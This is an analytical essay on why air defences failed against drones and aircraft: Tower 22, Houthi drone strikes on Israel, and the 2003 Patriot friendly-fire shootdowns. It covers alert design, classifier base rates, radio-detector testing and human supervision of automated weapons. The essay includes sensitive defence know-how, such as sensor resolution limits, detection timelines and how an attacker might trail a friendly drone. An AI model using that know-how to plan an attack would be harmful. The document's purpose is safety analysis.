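If software had controlled the camera, it could have aimed the camera at the unknown object within seconds of the ping. The radar supplies a bearing, a range and sometimes a height. Software converts these into the angle from the camera's position and turns the mount. It then searches around the predicted point, because the radar's measurement is never exact. Once it finds a moving object in the picture, it can keep the camera on the object and zoom in. Henderson recommends this direct handover from radar to camera.

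The camera might not have shown at once what the object was. It was still dark, so the camera would have needed a thermal sensor. A view two degrees wide covers about 420 metres at a distance of 12 km. If the sensor is 640 pixels across, a drone with a two-metre wingspan is only about three pixels wide, much like a large bird. At 3 km it is 12 pixels wide, but by then a drone flying at 50 metres per second is one minute away. Narrowing the view to half a degree gives 12 pixels at 12 km, but a radar error of half a degree would then leave the drone outside the picture, so the software has to search with a wide view before it zooms in.

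The crew at Tower 22 also had two aircraft to watch and, as far as the published account shows, one powerful camera. Automatic cueing would have had to turn that camera away from the landing, and the crew might have resisted the cueing or switched it off. A second camera would solve that problem. With only one, the system needs a rule that an unknown track takes priority over a known one, and the crew needs another way to follow the landing.

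Birds would take up much of the camera's time. If each check takes 15 seconds, one camera can examine 16 tracks in four minutes. With 40 tracks on the display, a full round takes ten minutes, and the drone could arrive before the camera checked it. The software would have to rank tracks by whether they were heading for the base and how soon they would reach it. The drone at Tower 22 would probably have ranked high, unless the radar estimated its course badly.

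Cueing a camera is one of the safer jobs to automate, because pointing it at a bird by mistake harms nobody. It would have helped whether the crew dismissed the drone as a bird or overlooked it. If they had dismissed it, they could have seen their mistake in the picture, and if they had overlooked it, the camera feed they were watching would have changed to show it. They would still have had to recognise a few warm pixels as a threat. Software could classify the image for them, but classification can fail too, as it did in July 2024 when a drone that Israeli defenders had classed as no threat hit Tel Aviv.

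### An alert that needs an answer

The screen at Tower 22 pinged to alert the crew, but they didn't have to respond. An escalating alert would have become harder to ignore the longer they left it. For example, the software might flash the track on every screen after 20 seconds without a response, call the shift leader after 40 and sound the take-cover alarm after 60. On that schedule, the alarm would have woken people on the base at 5.32.

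Escalation of this kind also helps a crew that doesn't feel entitled to decide. At Tower 22, someone had to take responsibility for waking 350 people, whereas an escalating alert sounds the alarm unless someone takes responsibility for stopping it.

The escalation works only if the crew has not already dismissed the track. An operator who believes that a track is a bird can press "bird" within two seconds and stop the escalation, and a tired operator who has silenced alerts for 50 birds that night may press it before looking. If the crew did look at the drone and dismiss it, a simple acknowledgement button would have recorded the error without preventing it.

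A stricter design would make some answers expire. An object approaching at 50 metres per second can go from 12 km away to 9 km away in a minute, so if an operator marks a track as too distant, the software should later prompt for a new assessment. It could also require the operator to look at a camera image before marking a track as a bird. But each extra prompt slows the crew down, and with many tracks on the screen, the alerts could overwhelm them.

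### Sounding the alarm and firing a weapon

An automatic alarm could have skipped the crew altogether and sounded for any unknown object on course for the base. A short calculation shows how much less certainty such an alarm needs than a weapon does. Let p be the probability that the track is an attacking drone, B the harm that a correct response would prevent, and C the harm that a mistaken response would cause. Responding is worthwhile on average if

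p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

For a take-cover alarm, C is mostly lost sleep and work. If a correct warning prevents a thousand times as much harm as a false alarm causes, the base should sound the alarm whenever the probability that the track is hostile exceeds about 0.1 per cent. For a weapon, C may be the death of a friendly crew. If that is as bad as letting the drone through, the defenders should fire only when the probability exceeds 50 per cent. A track with a 5 per cent chance of being hostile therefore justifies sounding the alarm but not firing.

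Repeated false alarms still do harm. Waking 350 people for 15 minutes deprives them of nearly 88 hours of sleep in total, at a base where exhaustion was already a problem. Some alerts last far longer, as the one at Port Shuaiba did. People also stop obeying alerts. The airman who described the broken radar said nobody at Tower 22 followed the rules when the base turned off its lights during air-raid alerts. If frequent alarms halve the number of people who run for cover, the next correct alarm does half as much good.

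A base might therefore set its threshold well above 0.1 per cent, at say 2 per cent. Suppose that on an ordinary night an unknown object flying towards Tower 22 has a 0.5 per cent chance of being hostile, which is too low to sound the alarm. If intelligence about a planned attack multiplies the odds by ten, the probability rises to about 5 per cent, and the same object triggers the alarm. A commander could make that change at 4 am by altering one setting. The crew were instead told to stay vigilant, and had to work out for themselves what to do differently.

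The American drone would have been the hardest case for the software. It too was a small aircraft approaching the base, so without data on friendly flights the alarm would have sounded for every returning drone. Exempting the whole landing route would remove those false alarms, but an attacker could then fly a drone in behind a returning one. The exemption should apply only to one identified track whose position the drone's own data link confirms, so that a second object nearby still counts as unknown.

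Even a correct alarm might not have saved all three soldiers. Bunkers at such bases protect people much better than the thin-walled housing does, but they are not built to survive a heavy direct hit. A late alarm can also bring people into the open just as the drone arrives. Software that calculates the time remaining could announce whether to run for a bunker or drop to the floor. Three minutes would have been enough for many people to reach shelter, and the mother of Sergeant Kennedy Sanders, one of the dead, told The Washington Post that the crew "did have time to alert them".

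The alarm is well suited to having a human on the loop, with the siren sounding after a minute unless the crew cancels it and gives a reason. If the crew fails to cancel a false alarm because it is distracted, exhausted or unsure of its authority, people are woken unnecessarily. Connecting a gun to the same timer would be far more dangerous. That morning it could have fired at the returning American drone if the software had confused the two tracks, and later at a helicopter coming for the wounded if nobody had entered its flight.

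## Tel Aviv, 2024: a drone classed as no threat

The radars at Tower 22 did not classify what they detected, so a tired crew had to tell birds from drones. Israel's air force had far more equipment and experience, but its operators also classified detections largely by hand. On 19 July 2024 an Israeli radar picked up a long-range attack drone approaching Tel Aviv from the sea, but nobody treated it as a threat.

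### Six minutes on the radar

The drone hit an apartment building a block from the seafront at 3.12 am. It killed Yevgeny Ferder, a 50-year-old who reportedly worked at the hostel next door, and wounded at least ten other people, according to Michigan Public (2024). The Houthis, an Iran-backed movement in Yemen, said they had launched it.

Two reports give the wrong month. *IAF says human error responsible for lethal UAV attack* (Lappin and Binnie) dates the attack to 19 June, and a photo caption in *IAF tracked drone that hit Tel Aviv for 6 minutes* (Fabian, 2024) gives 18 June. News reports from the time put the attack on a Friday, which fits 19 July but neither June date, and the air force briefed journalists on its investigation on 22 July.

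The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) identified the drone as a Samad-3, an Iranian-made type with a usual range of about 1,500 km. The Houthis had apparently cut its explosive load from 18 kg to under 10 kg to make room for fuel. It flew west to Africa, north over Sudan and Egypt, out over the Mediterranean and then back east towards the city. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF reveals full story of how Houthi drone struck Tel Aviv* puts the journey at 2,600 km in about 16 hours, an average of 45 metres per second. (The same article gives a speed of 80 to 100 km/h, at which the drone would have covered no more than 1,600 km.)

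Fabian reports that the air force followed the drone for around six minutes, in which it would have flown about 16 km. No siren sounded and nobody fired. Zitun's *'Bad incident'* quotes the military's first statement: "There was an opportunity to shoot it down." The imaginary air base had less than a third of that time against a drone of similar speed, so a shortage of time does not explain the failure.

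### What the operators had to judge

At the briefing on 22 July, an air force official said that the system had detected the drone but that human error had led to it being classed as a non-threat. According to Lappin and Binnie, he also said that operators interpreted the radar data themselves, rather than relying on automatic classification, and discounted harmless aircraft, birds and clouds.

The drone came from the west, as most civilian flights to Israel do, and the official thought this might have contributed to the error. But he also said that it was flying much lower than an airliner and that the air force had expected attacks from the west. At about the same time, the defenders were dealing with another drone from the east, which they shot down.

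The Jerusalem Post's account leaves more doubt about whether anyone classified the drone at all, because the soldier at the screen either missed the blip or dismissed it after nine months of false ones. There is the same uncertainty about Tower 22. The newspaper also reports that the warning systems recognised the threat when the drone was five minutes away, which is hard to reconcile with the sirens not sounding.

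The drone also appeared on radar only intermittently and used civilian flight corridors, according to Campa, Braverman and colleagues (2024) in *Iran Update, July 22, 2024*. They report that the IDF concluded the Houthis had not coordinated with the militia in Iraq that sent the other drone, and note that the two launches were hours apart. The gap is weak evidence against coordination, because anyone who wanted the drones to arrive together would have launched the one from Yemen much earlier.

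The label "non-threat" combines a class, an identity and a decision. An operator might use it for a flock of birds, a private aeroplane or a friendly drone, and the next person to look at the track could not tell which. The IDF's spokesman denied that the operators had mistaken this drone for a friendly one, but the military has not said what they thought it was.

### How software classifies a track

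Classification software compares sensor measurements with those expected from each kind of object. Speed and flight path are the easiest evidence to use because every radar track contains them. Few birds can sustain 45 metres per second, and clouds drift with the wind, so speed alone would have ruled out much of what the Israeli operators were used to discounting. To rule out a light aeroplane, the software also needs the object's height, flight plans and any transponder reply.

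A spinning propeller leaves a pattern in the radar echo. An object moving towards the radar at speed v shifts the frequency of the echo by

f = 2v / λ

where λ is the radar's wavelength. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a drone approaching at 45 metres per second shifts the echo by 3,000 hertz. If its propeller tips move at 150 metres per second, they spread parts of the echo up to 10,000 hertz to either side of that. A two-bladed propeller turning 6,000 times a minute produces 200 such flashes a second, while a large bird beats its wings only a few times a second. The radar has to dwell on the drone long enough to see the pattern. An antenna that turns once every four seconds, with a beam one degree wide, illuminates the drone for 11 milliseconds per turn and catches about two flashes. A radar that can hold its beam still for a tenth of a second catches 20.

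Radio receivers compare the signals they pick up with those of known drones and controllers. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, evades these receivers by steering small attack drones through fibre-optic cable instead of by radio. Experts interviewed for *Israel’s military and tech industry race to counter Hezbollah’s latest threat* (Diamond, 2026) said that defenders often need a combination of optical, acoustic, radar and laser sensors to identify such drones.

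Camera images usually go to a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples. It gives each class a raw score z and commonly converts the scores into shares with the formula

share of class i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z) over all classes)

Suppose the network has only three classes and scores an image 4 for fixed-wing drone, 2 for bird and 1 for quadcopter. These scores convert to shares of about 84, 11 and 4 per cent. Before rounding, the shares always add up to 100 per cent, even if the image shows a balloon, because the network has no class for balloons.

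Fusion combines all this evidence into one score. In a common method, the software asks of each measurement how many times likelier it would be if the track were hostile than if it were harmless, and multiplies the odds by that number:

odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

If one track in 1,000 is hostile, the odds that a given track is hostile start at 1 to 999. Suppose its speed is ten times as likely for a hostile drone as for anything else, its propeller pattern five times as likely and its camera image 20 times as likely. Multiplying the three gives 1,000, which brings the odds to about even.

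The multiplication is valid only if each measurement adds new information. A light aeroplane has both the speed and the propeller of a drone, so once the speed has ruled out birds, the propeller pattern adds little evidence. Software that treats the two measurements as independent counts the same evidence twice. If the propeller pattern's true factor is 1 instead of 5, the software reports a 50 per cent probability that the track is hostile when it should report 17.

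### One hostile track in a thousand

Even an accurate classifier raises mostly false alerts when hostile drones are rare. If one of 1,000 tracks is hostile, a classifier that is right on 95 per cent of hostile and harmless tracks alike will wrongly flag about 50 of the 999 harmless ones. A better classifier might still be right on 95 per cent of hostile tracks but on 99.9 per cent of harmless ones, so that it wrongly flags about one.

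| Average result per 1,000 tracks | 95% right on harmless tracks | 99.9% right on harmless tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks flagged | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Harmless tracks flagged | about 50 | about 1 |
| Chance that an alert is real | 1.9% | 49% |

The better classifier cuts false alerts by a factor of 50 but detects no more drones. The thresholds worked out for Tower 22 were 2 per cent for sounding a siren and 50 per cent for firing a weapon. Alerts from the first classifier fall just below the siren threshold, while those from the second justify a siren but fall just below the weapon threshold.

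A single accuracy figure does not show any of this, because a program that labelled every track harmless would be right 99.9 per cent of the time and still miss every attack.

Hostile tracks over Israel were probably rarer than one in 1,000. Berman (2024), in *Hezbollah UAV that killed 4 dropped off radar, then briefly reappeared*, reports that hundreds of objects, including birds, fly just above the buildings at any moment, and that Israel's enemies launched about 1,200 drones in the first year of the war, or about three a day. If we guess that 300 objects are in the air at once and that each stays on the radar for ten minutes, there would be some 43,000 tracks a day, of which roughly one in 13,000 is hostile. With that many tracks, even the better classifier would raise about 43 false alerts a day for three real ones, and the first would raise more than 2,000. A busy coast at war could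 easily have more tracks.

### A controller without a drone

A false alert can also come from real drone equipment. In *Controller-Only False Confirmation in Passive RF UAV Link Detection* (2026), Upadhyay, Paudyal and two colleagues at George Mason University tested how a radio detector responds when a drone's controller is on but the drone is off. They note that most earlier studies tested detectors only against background radio traffic such as Wi-Fi.

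They used three consumer drones, a DJI Phantom 3 4K, a Hubsan H501S and a DJI Mavic Mini. In each of 20 rounds, two receivers scanned the 2.4 and 5.8 gigahertz bands with no drone equipment on, with each controller on alone, and with each controller linked to its drone. The researchers trained a simple detector on the power received in each part of the bands, using only the background scans and the linked ones. On those two conditions it did almost perfectly. It confirmed 59 of 60 linked drones and rejected all 20 background scans, an average success rate of 99.2 per cent. Then they gave it the 60 scans of a controller alone, and it reported a linked drone in 30 of them. (Their breakdown by model, 19 for the Phantom, six for the Hubsan and two for the Mavic, adds up to only 27.)

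Adding controller-only scans to the training data reduced false confirmations to 35 per cent, while the detector still confirmed 90 per cent of linked drones. Upadhyay and colleagues then tried a stricter rule, which confirms a drone only above one threshold, rejects it below another and otherwise defers. False confirmations dropped to 5 per cent, but the detector confirmed only 40 per cent of linked drones and deferred on 59 of the 140 scans.

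The results depended heavily on the drone model. The signal at 5.8 gigahertz was about 350 times as strong when the Mavic was linked to its controller as when the controller was on alone. In a follow-up with a phone connected to the Phantom's controller, linking the drone raised the power in the most useful part of the 2.4 gigahertz band by a factor of at most 2.4, because Wi-Fi between the phone and the controller already filled it. With so small a difference, no threshold can fully separate a linked drone from the phone and controller alone.

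The short scan also took 28.9 seconds on average, although the receivers listened for only eight. Starting up, retuning and moving data took the rest. The scan would use nearly all of the 32 seconds available against a small drone detected at 1 km.

All the measurements took place indoors, with the equipment about two metres from the antennas, so the rates are weak evidence of how a detector would perform on an airfield. The study does show that a detector can score 99.2 per cent on the comparison its designers chose and do no better than chance on one they left out. The option to defer, which lets the software return "unknown", is also worth having in other classifiers.

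### Unfamiliar drones and unknown intentions

Another paper, *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026), examines testing on the wrong examples. It uses two invented scenarios, rather than an experiment, to work out what a buyer should demand. Janssens and Middeldorp define "probability hacking" as adjusting data or performance measures until the accuracy figure looks good enough, even if nobody means to deceive.

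In the civilian scenario, a start-up wins a contract to protect a public event but has not told the buyer that it trained its radar software only on small fixed-wing drones. The attackers use a rotary-wing drone, and the software misses it. In the military scenario, the buyer requires 85 per cent accuracy, and the manufacturer meets that figure using data that was collected in clear weather and tampered with by an employee. A hailstorm then triggers the system too early. The commander acts on the warning, and the defenders have no time to reload before the real attack destroys the base.

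The scenarios don't show how often such failures happen, but the first follows from how these programs learn. Software learns the features that separate its training examples. If every drone in the data has wings and flies steadily forward, the software may come to rely on steady forward flight and reject a quadcopter that hovers. Its measured accuracy can still be high, because the test data came from the same kind of drone. Upadhyay and colleagues held back one round of scans at a time for testing, but every round included all three drone models, so their figures don't predict performance on a fourth. Measuring that would require training the software without any recordings of one model, then testing it on that model.

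Janssens and Middeldorp want developers to register their research design before they build the system, including their choice of data and the errors it may contain. They argue that a commander can't check the software's output in real time and must be able to trust it blindly, so the checking has to happen earlier. Registration would have exposed the lack of rotary-wing drones in the start-up's data. It would be less effective against the employee who tampered with the data; for that, a buyer would do better to keep some test recordings that the manufacturer has never seen.

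The score also depends on the mix of examples in training. If half of them were hostile, a score of 90 per cent means the evidence favours "hostile" by nine to one. Where only one track in 1,000 is hostile, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of 0.9 per cent. An operator who reads the score as the chance of an attack therefore overestimates it by a factor of 100.

Correcting for the mix does not reveal the pilot's intent either. Janssens and Middeldorp use a sequence of steps from the Dutch defence ministry in which "designation of intent" is a separate step after classification and identification. The analyst Seth Frantzman is more optimistic. In The Media Line's *Israel Confronts Drone Challenges With AI and Multilayered Defense Strategies* (2024), he says that designers can train artificial intelligence to distinguish a teenager flying a commercial drone from somebody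 using a similar one maliciously. Flight behaviour can provide evidence of intent, since a hobbyist is unlikely to fly straight at a fuel store. But the software would need many recorded attacks to learn from, and an attacker who circled like a hobbyist until the last ten seconds would look harmless for most of the time available to respond.

### Whether a classifier would have caught the drone

Automated classification software would probably have flagged the drone. A steady track over the sea at 45 metres per second, far below an airliner's height and matching no flight plan, is suspicious whatever made it. Simple rules about speed and height could have picked it out without any training on the Samad-3, which is an advantage because the Houthis had given this drone a new engine, longer wings and carbon fibre parts, any of which might have changed its radar signature. The main reason for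 doubt is the gaps in the track. The Jerusalem Post reported the military's explanation that different radars cover different sectors. Software that started a new track after each gap would have had only a short stretch of flight to judge.

Flagging the track would not have shown whose aircraft it was, because a private aeroplane flying low without a working transponder could have produced the same track. But the defenders could have sounded the sirens without knowing, and with five minutes left, many residents would have had time to get to shelter.

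A flag might well have drawn the soldier's attention to an overlooked blip, but it would have been less useful for a blip the soldier had already dismissed, especially if there were 50 false alerts for every real one.

### What Israel changed

The air force first increased its fighter patrols and doubled the number of radar operators so that at least two people would watch each picture. The Jerusalem Post wrote that this should double the chance of identifying such threats, though adding a second operator does not double that chance. If each operator independently misses a tenth of the threats, together they miss a hundredth. But two people who look at the same patchy track, and both expect airliners from the west, will often make the same mistake.

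In October 2024 a Hezbollah drone killed four soldiers at a training base. Israeli aircraft had chased it until it disappeared from radar, and the air force assumed it had crashed. It reappeared for a minute, but nobody recognised it as a drone. Berman reports that under new rules the air force would sound sirens over wider areas, accepting more false alarms, and would treat a vanished drone as still flying until it had evidence of a crash.

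In December, a drone from Yemen hit a building in Yavne, south of Tel Aviv. This time the operators had marked the track as suspicious, and a helicopter and other defences were ready to intercept. Israel National News reports that they held fire because the drone might have been a civilian aircraft and they could not track it continuously. Holding fire was defensible, but no sirens sounded either, because nobody had classed the aircraft as hostile. The inquiry called the lack of sirens an error and concluded that warnings need "to be extensive even when there is not a clear classification", as quoted in i24NEWS's *IDF probe says Air Force at fault for Houthi UAV*.

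Nine months later, in September 2025, a Houthi drone struck the passenger terminal at Ramon Airport in southern Israel and lightly injured eight people. Radar had detected the drone, but according to Ynet's *IDF*, the interception and alert systems did not activate because it had not been classified as hostile. The siren therefore still depended on the classification, although the Yavne inquiry had wanted to separate the two. The drone was a familiar type, and the military found no sign of a technical malfunction. It did not say whether a person or a program had classified the drone.

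By the 2026 war with Iran, the IDF was using software called Rom, which connects to radars and other sensors, detects and classifies drones, and alerts troops and the air force. CTech's *From drones to warnings* (2026) reports that a senior official told reporters the IDF does not let artificial intelligence make autonomous decisions, particularly in matters of life and death. The official also credited AI-driven alerts with timely warnings to specific units in at least two cases. The military has published no rate of missed drones or false alerts, so these cases don't establish how reliable the software is. Yeshiva World News' *DRONE DEFENSE*, relaying the Israeli broadcaster N12, describes a later system that links the sensors and their software directly to the warning network and delivers an alert within seconds.

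By October 2026 the IDF was answering questions about the opposite error, mistaking harmless objects for drones. Sirens had sounded in the border village of Arab al-Aramshe for an object that, after about 12 hours of searching on the ground, the military judged to be most likely a balloon or something similar. The day after the sirens, it fired an interceptor at another suspicious object over southern Lebanon. It was still reviewing the result when *The distinction between a drone and a bird can be very small* (Lappin, 2026) described a rise in reports of false detections. The IDF's spokesperson said that "no risks are taken" because drones and birds can look so similar. That policy wastes an interceptor if the object is a bird, and could kill people if it is a light aeroplane.

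## Patriot, 2003: when the machine identified and people agreed

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the software in the US Army's Patriot missile system labelled two friendly jets as incoming missiles. The crews accepted the labels, and three airmen died. This was the opposite of the error in the Israeli case, where operators judged a radar track for themselves and missed a real attack.

Although neither the jets nor the missiles that the crews feared were drones, the case is the best-documented example of software doing most of the identifying and much of the deciding under time pressure. Patriot's targets now include drones as well. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, lists uncrewed surveillance aircraft among them, and CSIS's *Patriot* adds loitering munitions, which are drones that can wait over an area before diving on a target.

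### What the crew could see and stop

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station. The software compares each track's flight path, other characteristics and IFF reply with stored criteria for different kinds of target. In 2003 the important kinds were aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions. The crew see the result as a symbol on a screen. They can query the system for the evidence behind the symbol, but Army training began to stress doing so only after the war.

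In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's software ranks the threats and a person must authorise each shot, which puts a human in the loop. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator halts the engagement, so the human is on the loop. The crew can also abort a missile in flight or prevent launches by keeping the launchers on standby.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who began studying Patriot for the Army in the late 1970s, argues that Safeguard's logic suited its mission but not lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and tracks are ambiguous. The automatic mode was also mostly all-or-nothing, with few points where an operator could influence an engagement without stopping it.

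When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. The 1991 Gulf War led the Army to change this policy, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through each step. By 2002, official guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

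### The Tornado

At 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet and killed both crew members.

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reconstructs the engagement. The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF signal and got no reply. The track met all the software's criteria, and the rules of engagement allowed the battery to defend itself, so the crew fired. CSET reports that a person confirmed the shot in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, which fits the British report's description of a crew deciding whether to launch.

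The British board of inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria. Programmers had made the criteria broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, rather than only those Iraq was known to have, and a jet descending towards its runway met them.

IFF failed in two ways. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that may not have triggered a cockpit warning. The ground crew had checked the transponder before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the flight. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, which might have identified the Tornado, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. Pilots had procedures for flying with a failed transponder, but this crew did not know that theirs had failed.

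The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the battery reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery worked apart from its battalion, not that the machine fired by itself. The board thought that a fuller picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

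The crew had about one minute to decide. They faced that deadline only because the software had misclassified the Tornado, which was coming in to land, as an anti-radiation missile, which has to be stopped within a minute. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The crew couldn't know the classification was wrong, and if the missile had been real, waiting might have killed them. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

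US Central Command's investigation took a narrower view, attributing the misidentification to the failed transponder and clearing the crew of negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That explanation is incomplete because people could have changed the criteria and the training and supplied the missing codes before the Tornado took off, even though some transponder failures are unavoidable.

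### The F-16

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 south of the Iraqi city of Najaf. The pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one. According to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* and the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, the pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who found that "more than a few" allied airmen had to manoeuvre hard and call radar control planes to get a Patriot battery to release its lock. The three official incidents therefore understate how often Patriot batteries treated friendly aircraft as possible targets.

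### The F/A-18

UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot, wrote in his last e-mail home that avoiding Patriot missiles was one of his main concerns. On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed him near Karbala as he was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises Central Command's findings. One battery reported an Iraqi missile to a command centre, which also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front reported a missile heading for its own position. The agreement made both batteries and the command centre "increasingly confident" that the threat was real.

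Their reports were probably not independent. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that when two Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create a "ghost track" that looked like a ballistic missile. If both reports came from the same interference, the second added no evidence.

Sources disagree about who decided to fire. According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, when the missile track appeared, the officer in charge there ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, with the software still in automatic mode, so that someone would take a second look before any shot. Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that a ready launcher would fire at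 once.

If Hawley is right, the precaution failed because the officer understood a switch to mean "get ready", but with the software in automatic mode it also meant "fire". An Army board later recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, which Hawley considers unfair.

He also doubts that the computer was tracking White's aircraft. He thinks the interceptor flew towards a missile that did not exist, switched on its own seeker and found White's F/A-18 nearby. If so, a working transponder might not have saved White, because the crew were checking a track that was not his aircraft's.

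People in the field knew that Patriot produced false tracks. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes a reporter named Riggs, who was in a Patriot command post when the screens showed incoming missiles. A technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran in shouting at the crew not to shoot.

### Two errors in eleven engagements

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting. Patriot crews fired at all nine. They certainly destroyed eight and probably destroyed the ninth. None of the nine killed anyone or did any damage. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that crews deliberately did not fire at another six missiles because of where they were going to land.

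Adding the two friendly aircraft gives 11 engagements, the total Hawley uses. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent, but his count includes the F-16, which no Patriot fired at. The error rate depends heavily on what the two shootdowns are compared with.

| Compared with | Friendly aircraft hit | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All engagements | 2 | 11 | 18% |
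| Engagements of supposed ballistic missiles | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Engagements of supposed anti-radiation missiles | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Coalition flights | 2 | 41,000 | 0.005% |

The software looks dangerously error-prone in the first row of the table but extremely accurate in the last. Both rows are correct, because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile that Patriot engaged. As with the alerts over Israel, the share of engagements that are mistakes depends on how rare real attacks are. If Patriot had engaged 900 real missiles among the same number of flights, the same two mistakes would have made up 0.2 per cent of engagements. A setting that is sensible in a heavy missile attack can therefore be dangerous when attacks are rare, even if the software performs identically in both.

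The Defense Science Board similarly judged Patriot's largely automatic operation, and the training to trust it, appropriate for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to Iraq. It also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very badly, as it had in many exercises, and that air-defence systems shared too little data, so a battery could be "very much alone". It recommended repairing IFF, setting up safe return corridors for aircraft and giving operators more control. The board admitted that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes, so its findings are more reliable on general weaknesses than on what happened in any one control station.

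### Why supervision takes more skill

Hawley argues that a crew needs more skill when a computer does more of the work, because automation takes over the routine engagements and leaves people the unusual ones. To recognise the software's mistakes, an operator has to know how it produces its results and where they are unreliable. But a person who mostly watches gets little practice, and attention fades when nothing happens for hours. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

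After 1991 the Army did the opposite of what this argument requires and reduced both its crews' experience and their training. Hawley had warned in a 1992 paper against relying on the automatic mode, and a member of the 2003 investigation team later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong. Hawley concludes that an automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

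Ding disagrees about the remedy. He argues that more experienced operators would probably not have made the system much safer, because the IFF problems left them too little time and information to overrule the software. He blames a development process in which Raytheon heard from users only when the design was nearly finished. Since 1991, the Pentagon had spent $3 billion on improving Patriot's performance against ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

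The Tornado case supports Hawley more than Ding allows. Testers had already found, as Ding notes, that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army had neither fixed the fault nor taught crews about it. A crew who knew about it would have had a reason to wait, and waiting would probably have been enough to prevent the shootdown. Riggs's story also supports Hawley, since the technician knew the software well enough to distrust the screen. For the F/A-18, Ding's explanation is stronger. Even a skilled crew would have struggled to doubt a track that two radars had confirmed, and a better-designed system would have warned them that the radars were interfering with each other.

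Hawley is no longer sure what adequate training for such supervision would be, and he thinks it unreasonable to expect people to stay alert indefinitely. He also accepts near-autonomous operation against a saturation attack, where people who insisted on approving everything would be overwhelmed.

### The Navy's Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system, which ships use against aircraft and missiles, can work almost as automatically as Patriot. CSET compares the two because the Army and Navy used similar technology in different ways.

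| Function | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying tracks | manual or automatic | manual, or automatic through separate rules for IFF queries, identification and removing clutter |
| Recommending a shot | semi-automatic mode, a person fires | "Auto SM", a person fires |
| Firing | automatic mode, a person can halt it | "Auto-Special", a person can halt it |

Aegis crews can switch on the three identification rules one at a time and limit automatic IFF queries to a chosen area. The Navy also assigns several qualified sailors to identify a track, who can do so manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. CSET describes the Navy's approach as biased towards the human and the Army's as biased towards the system.

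That did not prevent a worse disaster on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending like an attacking fighter. CSET concludes that people trained to be sceptical of a machine can still misread it under stress.

Ding's account suggests that the machine contributed more to the mistake. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive heights themselves. An engineer on the project had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s, without success. Aegis may also have given the airliner a new track number without alerting anyone, and assigned its old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. If so, a sailor who asked about the old number received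 accurate data about the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner.

CSET's comparison is suggestive but can't show which approach is safer. It rests on a handful of accidents in different wars, and part of its evidence for the Navy's approach is a training manual from 1991, three years after the airliner was shot down. That manual warns that IFF equipment may malfunction, yet tells crews who are short of time to assume that a contact without a correct reply is an enemy. So the Navy, the more sceptical service, taught the same assumption that contributed to the Tornado's loss. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's more recent friendly-fire trouble.

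### What the Army changed

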